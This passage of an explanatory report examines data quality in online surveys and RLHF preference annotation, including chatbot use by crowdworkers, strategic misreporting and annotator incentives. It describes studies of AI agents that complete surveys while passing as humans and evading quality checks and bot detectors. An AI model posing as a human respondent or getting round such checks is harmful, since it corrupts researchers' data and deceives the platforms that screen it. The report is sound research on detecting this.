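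Trying to prevent AI use didn't guarantee better answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for another group on MTurk, they suspected at least 27.5% of using AI. But 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Some participants also seem to have tampered with the code that blocked pasting. On Prolific, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none when the survey asked people to avoid AI, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

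A single task is weak evidence about a worker's whole output. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) followed 408 Prolific workers through 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had donated their ChatGPT histories, and the researchers looked for messages sent while each worker was doing a study. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 1% of submissions, and the rate didn't detectably rise over that period.

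About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The average worker in the group had made more than 1,700 submissions, so even someone who very rarely used a chatbot would probably have done so at least once.

The 1% figure could be too low. Three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have, and people who cheat a lot may have been less willing to donate their histories. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly. Even a rate five times as high would be far below the one-third found for summaries.

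| Study | Platform and date | Task | Share with suspected AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summarising an abstract | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarising an abstract | 33–35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 2025 | Short survey with open questions | 84% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Short survey with open questions | 8% of people |
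| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | All kinds of study | 1% of submissions |

### AI agents that take surveys by themselves

An AI agent can complete a survey without a person reading the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one whose answers looked human and passed the usual quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities and monitors behaviour over many studies. Two of the five have worked for or advised the recruitment platform Prolific, but the distinction is sound.

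Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for signs of AI agents. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers on MTurk probably came from older, cruder survey bots, because they were poor, whereas real chatbots did better than people on most of the same measures.

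According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents in a trial and none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific also paid for the study and hasn't let outsiders test the detector, as Westwood points out. An agent designed to evade the detector might do better than the five in the trial.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, report higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed their tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people they had verified in person. The 12 tests included an attention check and a check for suspicious pasting, which people could also fail by being inattentive or copying from a chatbot. The failure rates therefore don't show what share of respondents were AI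 agents.

A person can pass a test designed to stop bots and then paste in a chatbot's answer, so such tests can't show that respondents wrote their own answers. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers on Prolific passed a visual test of this kind. According to *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific offers researchers double their money back for submissions from AI agents, but only if its own checks flag them, so refunds can't show how many agents the checks miss.

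Some commercial agents are also unreliable tools for cheating on surveys. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Gemini completed none of its 90 attempts. Claude completed none of its 30 attempts when the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity completed 28 surveys, but in 27 of them it ticked the box for having used AI. Newer agents, or agents built for fraud, may behave differently.

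### False locations, extra accounts and shared answers

Many surveys accept only people in the United States, but workers elsewhere can get around this with software that makes their computers appear to be there. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated MTurk accounts with a record of bad data. They showed the account holders pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% used the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant.

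An Indian immigrant in Ohio might also write "brinjal", so the test can wrongly flag individuals. But immigrants are unlikely to make up almost an entire group, and video interviews confirmed that the researchers were dealing with people abroad, many of whom spoke little English. The 96% applies only to accounts that already looked suspicious, so it doesn't show what share of all MTurk workers lied about where they lived.

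Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, used odder questions, such as whether the moon ever needs a haircut. A web search returned advice on timing a haircut by horoscope, so workers who pasted in a search result could be detected. A chatbot would probably give a better answer than the search did.

Litman's team also found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook. One person can operate several accounts through rented virtual computers, each with its own internet address. *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality* describes how researchers traced a batch of poor MTurk responses to one server farm, because the responses came from different internet addresses with identical map coordinates.

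*Upon Repeated Reflection*, which recruited American MTurk workers in August 2018, gives some idea of how common duplicate participation is. Of the 729 people who finished, the researchers removed 29 (4%) after checking for repeat participation, clusters of internet addresses and foreign locations. The 29 could include different members of one household, and the count misses anyone who disguised a second account well. The survey software had also blocked many attempts from Venezuela, and some of those workers came back with an apparent American location.

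Researchers know least about workers who share answers. Litman's team found online groups that exchanged tips on getting into surveys, but this doesn't show how often members share answers. In the drone survey, 20 of the 49 MTurk respondents had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Those 20 responses could have come from a group working together, one person with many accounts, or strangers using the same service to hide their location.

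Similar answers don't prove that people shared them either. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with, and six of the suspected AI users chose Alan Turing. The six could have copied from one another, or each could have asked the same chatbot.

### Boredom, confusion and bad pay

Random answers are the hardest to classify, because a worker who clicks without reading to save time produces the same data as one who is tired or confused. In an extreme case described by the Association for Psychological Science, Webb and Tangney judged in 2022 that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from real people, and blamed bots for the rest.

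Sulik, a psychologist, disputed this finding because it included unfinished questionnaires and relied on failed attention checks as proof of bots, although attentive people sometimes fail them too. The survey was also long, dull and badly paid. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. CloudResearch reports that 18% to 32% of respondents on three survey platforms were problematic or fraudulent, but it sells tools for removing such respondents, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

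A worker can lie to get into a study they aren't eligible for and still give poor but sincere answers. For example, someone might falsely claim to live in the United States to get paid, then do their best with questions they barely understand.

Workers also have complaints. They use completion codes to prove they have finished a task, and Clay Hamilton, an MTurk worker, told The Verge (2014) about being given fake ones. Hamilton said that Amazon refused to get involved in disputes and that the requester ignored every message. In The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), the journalist Sarah O'Connor recalls an American warehouse worker who earned $5 to $7 an hour from such tasks in the mid-2010s.

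These accounts help explain why someone might rush, but a few interviews aren't enough to establish that bad treatment causes cheating. Low pay isn't the whole explanation. Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour and promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect payment, yet everyone they flagged on Prolific denied using AI.

### Why a rate from one platform doesn't apply to another

The drone survey found a tenfold difference between MTurk and Prolific, even though the questions, pay and approval requirement were the same. The two platforms had different workers and safeguards. Prolific checks people's identity documents before they can join a study, which makes it harder to replace a banned account or pose as an American.

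Approval rates are a poor substitute for such checks, because a worker can cheat regularly and keep a nearly perfect record. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost exactly the same rate as for other submissions. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, researchers approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision.

Results also vary by task on a single platform. Workers have more reason to use a chatbot to summarise a medical abstract, which is tedious to do by hand, than to give their age, which takes less time to type than to paste. Among Prolific workers, AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Better pay may attract people who want to earn as much as possible, or researchers may pay more for difficult work.

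Studies that recruit openly on social media have even less protection against fraud. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a review in which 18 of 23 health studies that recruited online reported fraudulent responses. That is the share of studies with any fraud, so it can't be compared with the share of bad answers in one study.

Many of the most alarming figures come from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Some of its workers have presumably moved elsewhere, but they will face different checks there, so their behaviour on MTurk is a poor guide to what they can get away with now.

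Researchers can improve their own samples without knowing a platform's overall rate of cheating. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend running a preliminary study and inviting back only the people who gave good answers. This should work well if a few workers do most of the cheating. Without the 21 workers who used AI most, the rate of AI help on Prolific would have been 0.4% instead of 1%.

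### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose workers rate how offensive a comment is on a scale from 0 to 100, and each is typically off by 20 points. If their mistakes are independent, the ratings that are too high mostly cancel out those that are too low. The average of 100 ratings is typically off by only 2 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2.

Now suppose a third of the workers paste in the same chatbot's rating, which is also typically off by 20 points. Their errors are identical and can't cancel. For $n$ workers whose individual errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, and whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the error in the mean is

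$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is about 1/9, because that is the chance that two workers picked at random both used the chatbot. Hiring more workers now hardly reduces the error, since the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about 7 points and the average of 10,000 is still off by 6.7.

Random clicks do less harm because they are independent of one another, though they still make real differences look smaller. Careless respondents can also make the same mistake as each other. The problem accounts that Litman's team studied said "yes" more often than "no". If 4% of respondents say yes to everything, a survey that asks about drinking bleach will report that at least 4% of people do it. A 2020 survey reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, and later replications found serious problems with the data.

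AI-written answers resemble one another more than human answers do. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers mentioned more themes than human ones but expressed them in more similar ways. Only 11% of the suspected AI answers included a request that drone operators delete people's data, compared with 30% of the others. A survey with many AI-written answers would therefore underestimate how much people care about deletion, no matter how many people took part.

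How AI help affects a study's conclusions depends on the research question. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help with 10% of answers shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which AI help with 4.4% of answers inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

Errors in AI-written answers are easy to overlook because the answers are fluent and consistent. On Prolific in 2023, AI-written summaries of abstracts kept more of the essential keywords than human-written ones did. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that about one in seven of the researchers who had noticed AI-written responses kept them in their data and treated them like any other response.

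Checking workers' answers against the majority's can make the problem worse. If most workers paste in answers from the same chatbot, the majority answer is the chatbot's, and the requester rejects answers from people who did the work themselves.

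## Experiments with people who know their answers train an algorithm

Crowdworkers rarely have a reason to influence the outcome, but in a few experiments researchers have told participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers. These participants are in much the same position as annotators who compare AI outputs, because they can shape how a system behaves through their answers and aren't competing with anyone they judge.

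### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used this game to test whether people behave differently when they think they are training an AI. On Prolific, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of them that an AI would learn from their responses and that they would play against it in a later session. They told the other 103 nothing about training.

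The people training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, but treated fair offers the same way. The test statistics imply that the two groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by about 0.36 standard deviations. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

These players had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, because an AI that learned to make better offers would pay them more in the later session. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would face the AI they trained, and 107 that only other participants would. A control group of 101 again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Their rejection rates were almost the same, so the hope of a better deal later can't be the main reason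 they rejected more offers.

Rejecting an offer cost very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid each player 5% of their earnings from it, so turning down $3 cost at most 15 cents. Someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. Other research has found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that their players might have been less principled with larger sums.

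The same researchers later reported five experiments of this kind in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People again rejected more unfair offers whether or not they could benefit. The researchers also invited participants back to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept rejecting more unfair offers.

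Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Some players may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or may not have believed that the training had stopped. If players did believe the training had stopped, their later rejections weren't strategic, because there was no longer an AI to teach.

### Teaching fairness or following an impulse

It isn't clear that players were trying to teach the AI, even during training. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, people rejected unfair offers about as often when they were told that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. This makes it less likely that players were training a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. It also casts doubt on simple altruism as a motive, although some players may have imagined that the AI would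 be used outside the study.

Feeling watched could explain part of the effect. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI was learning from them, but the control group didn't. People who feel watched may want to look principled, much as participants in the die-roll experiments lied less when a computer had recorded the true result. Kool suggested to WashU that participants may not have thought about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

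*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this possibility by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. A player who accepted $1 out of $10 would teach the AI to accept $1, and in the next session could offer it $1 and keep $9. Accepting low offers would therefore earn the player more in both sessions, but participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues infer that people relied more on intuition than on calculation.

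Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing selfish manipulation, because fairness and personal gain required opposite choices. The result suggests that people don't automatically exploit a chance to train an AI to their own advantage. But to exploit this chance, they had to realise that accepting a bad offer now would let them make one later. Some may have missed this, just as players in the ranking game by Stelmakh, Shah and Singh often missed the best strategy at first.

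How much people know about the training also seems to matter. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, participants could agree to let an AI learn from their choices and could read how it would use those choices. Most agreed, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short explanations had similar effects.

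This is evidence against the idea that merely knowing an AI is learning from them makes people tougher. However, participants chose whether to read the disclosure, and people who read disclosures may also be more likely to reject unfair offers. If reading itself caused the change, a company that tells all its raters what their answers are for may still influence only the few who pay attention.

### Listeners who steer their recommendations

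Users of music and video services have a more personal reason to influence an algorithm, because it decides what they see or hear next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, compare two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user considers all the recommendations still to come and tries to maximise

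$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

where $Z_t$ is the item recommended at step $t$, $B_t$ is what the user does with it, $U$ is how much the user enjoys it, and $T$ is the number of recommendations. If there is only one recommendation, the two users behave alike.

Suppose a cat video would give someone 3 units of enjoyment, but watching it would fill their next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 1 unit each. If they skip it, they get ten other videos worth 2 units each. Watching gives 13 units and skipping gives 20, so a strategic user skips a video they would have liked. An algorithm that treats the skip as a sincere report will classify them as disliking cat videos.

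To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom they analysed 657. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group got no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences between the groups couldn't come from the songs.

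People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but this can't easily explain all the results. Those who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, such as pausing and jumping ahead, although nobody had told them the researchers were recording this. The promise of recommendations also had a larger effect on frequent users of music services, who presumably cared more about getting good recommendations. They rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for occasional users.

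The experiment is good evidence that people adapt to what they think an algorithm is learning, but it doesn't show that they gave false ratings, because it measured how often they reported their tastes and not how truthfully. Someone who clicks "like" on 12 songs instead of six may sincerely like all 12 and have decided that it is worth saying so. Skipping quickly through songs to rate more of them also gives the algorithm more information.

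The evidence of actual misreporting comes from a survey at the end, in which nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence algorithms in everyday life. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. That is strategic misreporting if ignoring a song counts as a report about it. But "nearly half" overestimates misreporting. The survey asked whether people ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and one of its examples was giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar songs. Most people who do that probably like the song. The examples may also have prompted some people to recall or exaggerate such behaviour.

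### Choosing a driving style for a car that might crash

A person may also change their answers to suit the system's abilities. Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver, but someone training a car that steers poorly might prefer the inland road, because the car could fall off the cliff if it copied the shorter route imperfectly.

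Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people think this way. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an AI system on people's preferences.) They told 259 participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

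People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious preferences about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video.

The p-value also makes the result look more secure than it is. Dandekar and colleagues excluded 113 participants who failed checks on their attention and confidence, then dropped another eight at random to leave three groups of 46. They analysed only the answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The videos may have affected who passed the checks or felt confident, in which case the remaining groups weren't fully comparable.

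A crash video could also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they believe about this car. To check what participants believed, the researchers asked them which skills the car still needed and had GPT-4 rate the answers. GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crashes as less favourable to the car's safety. This supports the explanation that their beliefs about the car had changed, but it doesn't show that those beliefs caused their choices.

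Even if the explanation is right, these participants weren't misreporting. The researchers had asked for preferences that would help a car improve, and someone who thinks the car is clumsy can sincerely prefer that it learn to drive cautiously. That choice would mislead the developer only if they took it to mean that the cautious clip showed better driving.

### Does teaching corrupt the data or improve it?

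The case that such changes are an improvement is strongest when people understand the system they are teaching. Dandekar and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which a robot had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The robot took random steps with a fixed probability, and simulated annotators compared its routes. The table shows how the robot's average score after training depended on how often it took random steps and how often the annotators assumed it did.

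| Annotators' assumption | Robot errs 0% of the time | Robot errs 10% | Robot errs 30% | Robot errs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four robots scored best when annotators knew the robot's true error rate, though the advantage was small for the robot that erred 30% of the time. The robot that erred 10% of the time scored better when annotators assumed it was perfect. Adapting to the robot's real abilities therefore worked better than assuming perfection only for the two robots that erred most. Annotators who misjudged the robot usually made it perform worse, even though they were trying to help.

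Treiman and colleagues, by contrast, describe the behaviour in their experiments as a problem for algorithms meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. They worry that people act differently when they know they are training an AI, so the AI learns from choices they wouldn't normally make.

Whether this does harm depends on what the developer wants the AI to learn. Suppose that in ordinary play 75% of people would accept $3 out of $10, and 95% would accept $5. An AI that maximized its earnings would offer $3, because keeping $7 three-quarters of the time earns $5.25 on average, compared with $4.75 for an even split. But suppose that only 60% of people accept $3 when they know they are training the AI. The $3 offer then seems to earn only $4.20 on average, so the AI learns to split the money evenly.

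These responses should please a developer who wants an AI that treats people fairly. But the same responses are the wrong data for a developer who wants to predict what people will accept, and that developer's AI will earn 50 cents less per game than it could.

The people training the AI also may not have been less sincere than the control group. Someone might think an offer of $2 out of $10 is insulting but normally take the money anyway. If they reject it when an AI is learning from them, their choice shows more accurately what they think is fair, even though it is less representative of how they ordinarily behave. This would be strategic misreporting only if they rejected an offer they considered acceptable, and the experiments didn't measure whether they did.

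A listener who ignores a favourite song is a clearer case, because the algorithm receives a false signal about the song. The signal may still help the listener by preventing too many recommendations of similar songs, but it becomes harmful if the service changes its algorithm. Cen and colleagues point out that data collected under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another. A new algorithm that recommended a better mixture of music could recommend that song without too many similar ones, but it would learn from the old data that the listener doesn't like it.

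Teaching can also go wrong because people disagree about what is good. It is reasonably clear what is fair when two strangers split $10, but Treiman and colleagues note that people disagree about whether a fair system for allocating kidneys should give priority to the youngest patients, the most urgent cases or those who have waited longest. An annotator who exaggerates to promote one of these principles may be as well-intentioned as the players who rejected $2 and still mislead the developer about what people want.

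Some people train algorithms with bad intentions. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The case shows that people will sometimes sabotage a system without being paid, but Tay's users were self-selected, anonymous and free to say whatever they liked.

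To encourage good teaching, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators how the current system behaves before they judge its outputs. They warn that a company could also use this to manipulate annotators, for example by hiding the system's failures, so they advise companies to show a representative sample of its behaviour. This should help people who want to improve the system but misjudge its abilities. It would not stop someone who wants the system to behave badly, and might show them where their answers would have most effect.

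### People who want different things from the same system

These experiments don't show what people do when they want a system to learn different things and try to outweigh each other. The players in the ultimatum game mostly pushed the AI in the same direction, the listeners who were promised recommendations expected them to reflect their own tastes, and nobody in the driving study stood to gain from a particular kind of car.

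Recent work on such conflicts is mainly theoretical. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) models a user who chooses what data to reveal to an algorithm whose goals differ from the user's. The algorithm is designed to allow for strategic behavior and tries to infer what the hidden data look like. Other theorists have designed training rules that discourage manipulation, though these rules somewhat reduce the quality of the trained system, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes. These models show what a perfectly calculating person would do. Real people may act differently, as did the ultimatum-game players who turned down a chance to train a submissive AI.

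An experiment could test whether raters misreport strategically by paying some participants when the trained system favours one kind of answer and others when it favours the opposite kind. A third group would judge the same items for a flat fee. If the first two groups' judgements differed from the third group's in opposite directions, and differed more when the payment was larger, the incentives would be the likely cause. Asking everyone for a second, private judgement, with a reward for accuracy, would help to show whether they had knowingly misreported or had come to believe the answers that would earn them more.

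## How likely strategic misreporting is among preference annotators

Most annotators who compare AI outputs get the same wage whichever response they choose, and some don't know whose model they are training. Their reasons to misreport depend mainly on how they are paid and checked, and on how much effort an honest answer takes.

### Who compares AI outputs in 2026

AI developers get much of their human feedback through companies that recruit contractors. One such company, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document showing that projects for OpenAI can include more than 10,000 contractors. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google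 may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten outside firms. These figures probably include many people who write prompts and model answers rather than compare outputs.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique possible replies. Internal documents show them training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. These contractors know which product their ratings will change. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

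Other contractors know much less. A worker whom 凤凰网 calls Katya took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. Her managers called the developer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor halted the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. On her next project she judged chatbot conversations until she was too tired to continue.

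AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that the median hourly rates advertised to US residents in early December 2026 ranged from $24 to $300 across platforms. The highest-paying platform offered work in law, medicine and finance. Nieman Lab reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays by the hour for tasks such as grading the accuracy and grammar of AI outputs.

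Preference data also come from crowdworkers whom researchers recruit on sites such as Prolific, from developers' own staff, and from chatbot users who give feedback unpaid. Some labels come from AI models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving models the guidelines written for human annotators and up to eight worked examples. The human version included passages on using language models, so not every project forbids annotators from using AI.

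Developers often check annotators' answers against those of someone the developers trust. When OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, it marked down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying they were "aligning to our preferences".

Whether a report is sincere depends on what the annotator was asked. Suppose an annotator dislikes bullet points but knows that the developer's guide favours them. If asked which response fits the guide better, the annotator can sincerely choose the one with bullet points. That choice is misreporting only if the question was which response the annotator prefers.

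### How strong each motive is

The table gives a rough judgement of each motive, based on the position each group is in rather than on measured rates of misreporting.

| Group | Pay motive | Outcome motive | Relationship motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Contractors | Strong | Usually weak | Weak, except when reviewing colleagues |
| Developers' employees | Weak | Moderate when judging their own team's model | Moderate |
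| Ordinary users | None | Moderate | Weak |

A crowdworker paid a fixed fee per comparison can earn more per hour by clicking without reading. Contractors on hourly pay gain nothing by finishing early unless they have a quota to meet. They are tempted instead to concentrate less or have a chatbot do the reading. But hourly workers can still be under pressure to hurry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, covers time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics as well as low wages.

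The prospect of future work should discourage cheating, but less so when that work is uncertain. Katya lost her first project through no fault of her own, and a contractor who expects the same to happen has less to lose by getting caught.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that annotators will answer at random to save effort unless somebody monitors them. They compare two kinds of bonus, one that pays a fixed sum to anyone whose checked work passes a threshold, and one that rises in proportion to measured quality. Neither works as well as paying for quality that the company could observe perfectly. If the company checks $n$ labels, the shortfall is roughly proportional to

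$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\ \text{for the threshold bonus, and}\ \frac{1}{n}\ \text{for the proportional bonus}$$

Checking 10,000 labels instead of 100 would therefore shrink the shortfall about 14-fold with a threshold and 100-fold with proportional pay. The mathematics doesn't show how many annotators would answer at random. Most players on flat pay in the candy game were always honest, but being honest took no effort there.

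The relationship motive is weak in most comparisons, because a chatbot can't take offence at a low rating. It matters more when people judge one another. Some contractors on OpenAI projects review other contractors' work for signs of AI use, and a colleague found to have used AI can lose their job. A reviewer may let a doubtful case through, much as New York's teachers raised scores that fell just short of a pass. A developer's employees may also hesitate to criticise a model that their colleagues spent months building.

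Most annotators have little reason to care about the outcome, and each is one of hundreds or thousands. The exception may be professionals who expect the model to take their work. Katya told 凤凰网 that she had lost her job to ChatGPT and was now being asked to train a model to do that job badly. She also said she liked the training work, so resentment doesn't necessarily lead to sabotage. Ordinary users have a milder interest in the outcome, because they may want more replies of a certain kind, like the listeners who ignored songs to influence their recommendations.

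### What contractors and leaked documents reveal

A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or purposely picked the worst, because they wanted to sabotage the training. If true, this is strategic misreporting meant to change the outcome, by someone with no competing entry and no financial stake in the result. But it is one anonymous account, and people who have done something unusual are more likely to contact a journalist. The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

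AI use seems to be more common. Cox interviewed three other contractors, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter. Mercor confirmed that its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

A contractor who submits a chatbot's judgement as their own, knowing that the contract forbids it, is misreporting for pay, though the chatbot's choice may match the one they would have made. Choosing a response takes only one click, so it is more tempting to use a chatbot for the written critique, and contractors who do so may still choose the better response themselves.

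Catching AI use fairly is hard. One OpenAI project's guidelines tell reviewers that AI detectors are unreliable and that they should judge the overall pattern, looking for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A fluent writer who works quickly could be wrongly flagged. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI spreadsheets listed some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

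Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises documents obtained by Inc. magazine about a Scale AI programme that was supposed to have experts train Google's AI. The documents, covering March 2023 to April 2024, describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of them got paid anyway, and that some who were caught returned by disguising their location. A former manager said that a single transfer had brought 800 spammers into their team.

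Scale AI disputed the story and said that it removed spam before anything reached customers. Even if the contractors are right, their complaints mostly concern written work, which may have been worse than the comparisons. Poor recruitment also explains some of the bad work. The former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the required degrees and that many weren't native English speakers. These contributors could give wrong answers sincerely, even if they had lied about their qualifications.

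These documents and Cox's interviews show that checks at annotation firms have sometimes failed and that some contractors break the rules for pay. They don't show what share of preference labels is knowingly false.

### Agreement between annotators

Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. That figure includes honest mistakes and sincere disagreement as well as cheating, so it is not an estimate of cheating alone.

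In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people on Prolific compared responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. They agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50%. The dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed with each other about 63% of the time. If sincere participants would also have agreed 63% of the time, random clicking could explain the lower figure only if about half of the participants did it, which is hard to believe because they also had to justify their choices. It is more likely that the participants had different tastes or that the selected responses were harder to compare.

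Gold questions, which are pairs in which one response is obviously better, don't solve this problem. An annotator who often chooses the worse response is probably careless or dishonest. But most of the useful information comes from less obvious pairs, for which there may be no correct answer. Someone who reads just carefully enough to spot an obviously bad response could pass the gold questions and guess on the other pairs.

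Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier choices instead of with an expert's. An annotator who clicks at random will contradict their earlier choice half the time when shown the same pair again, while one with unusual but stable preferences will repeat it. This is fairer to people who disagree with the expert, but it wouldn't catch someone who always chooses the longer response or asks the same chatbot both times.

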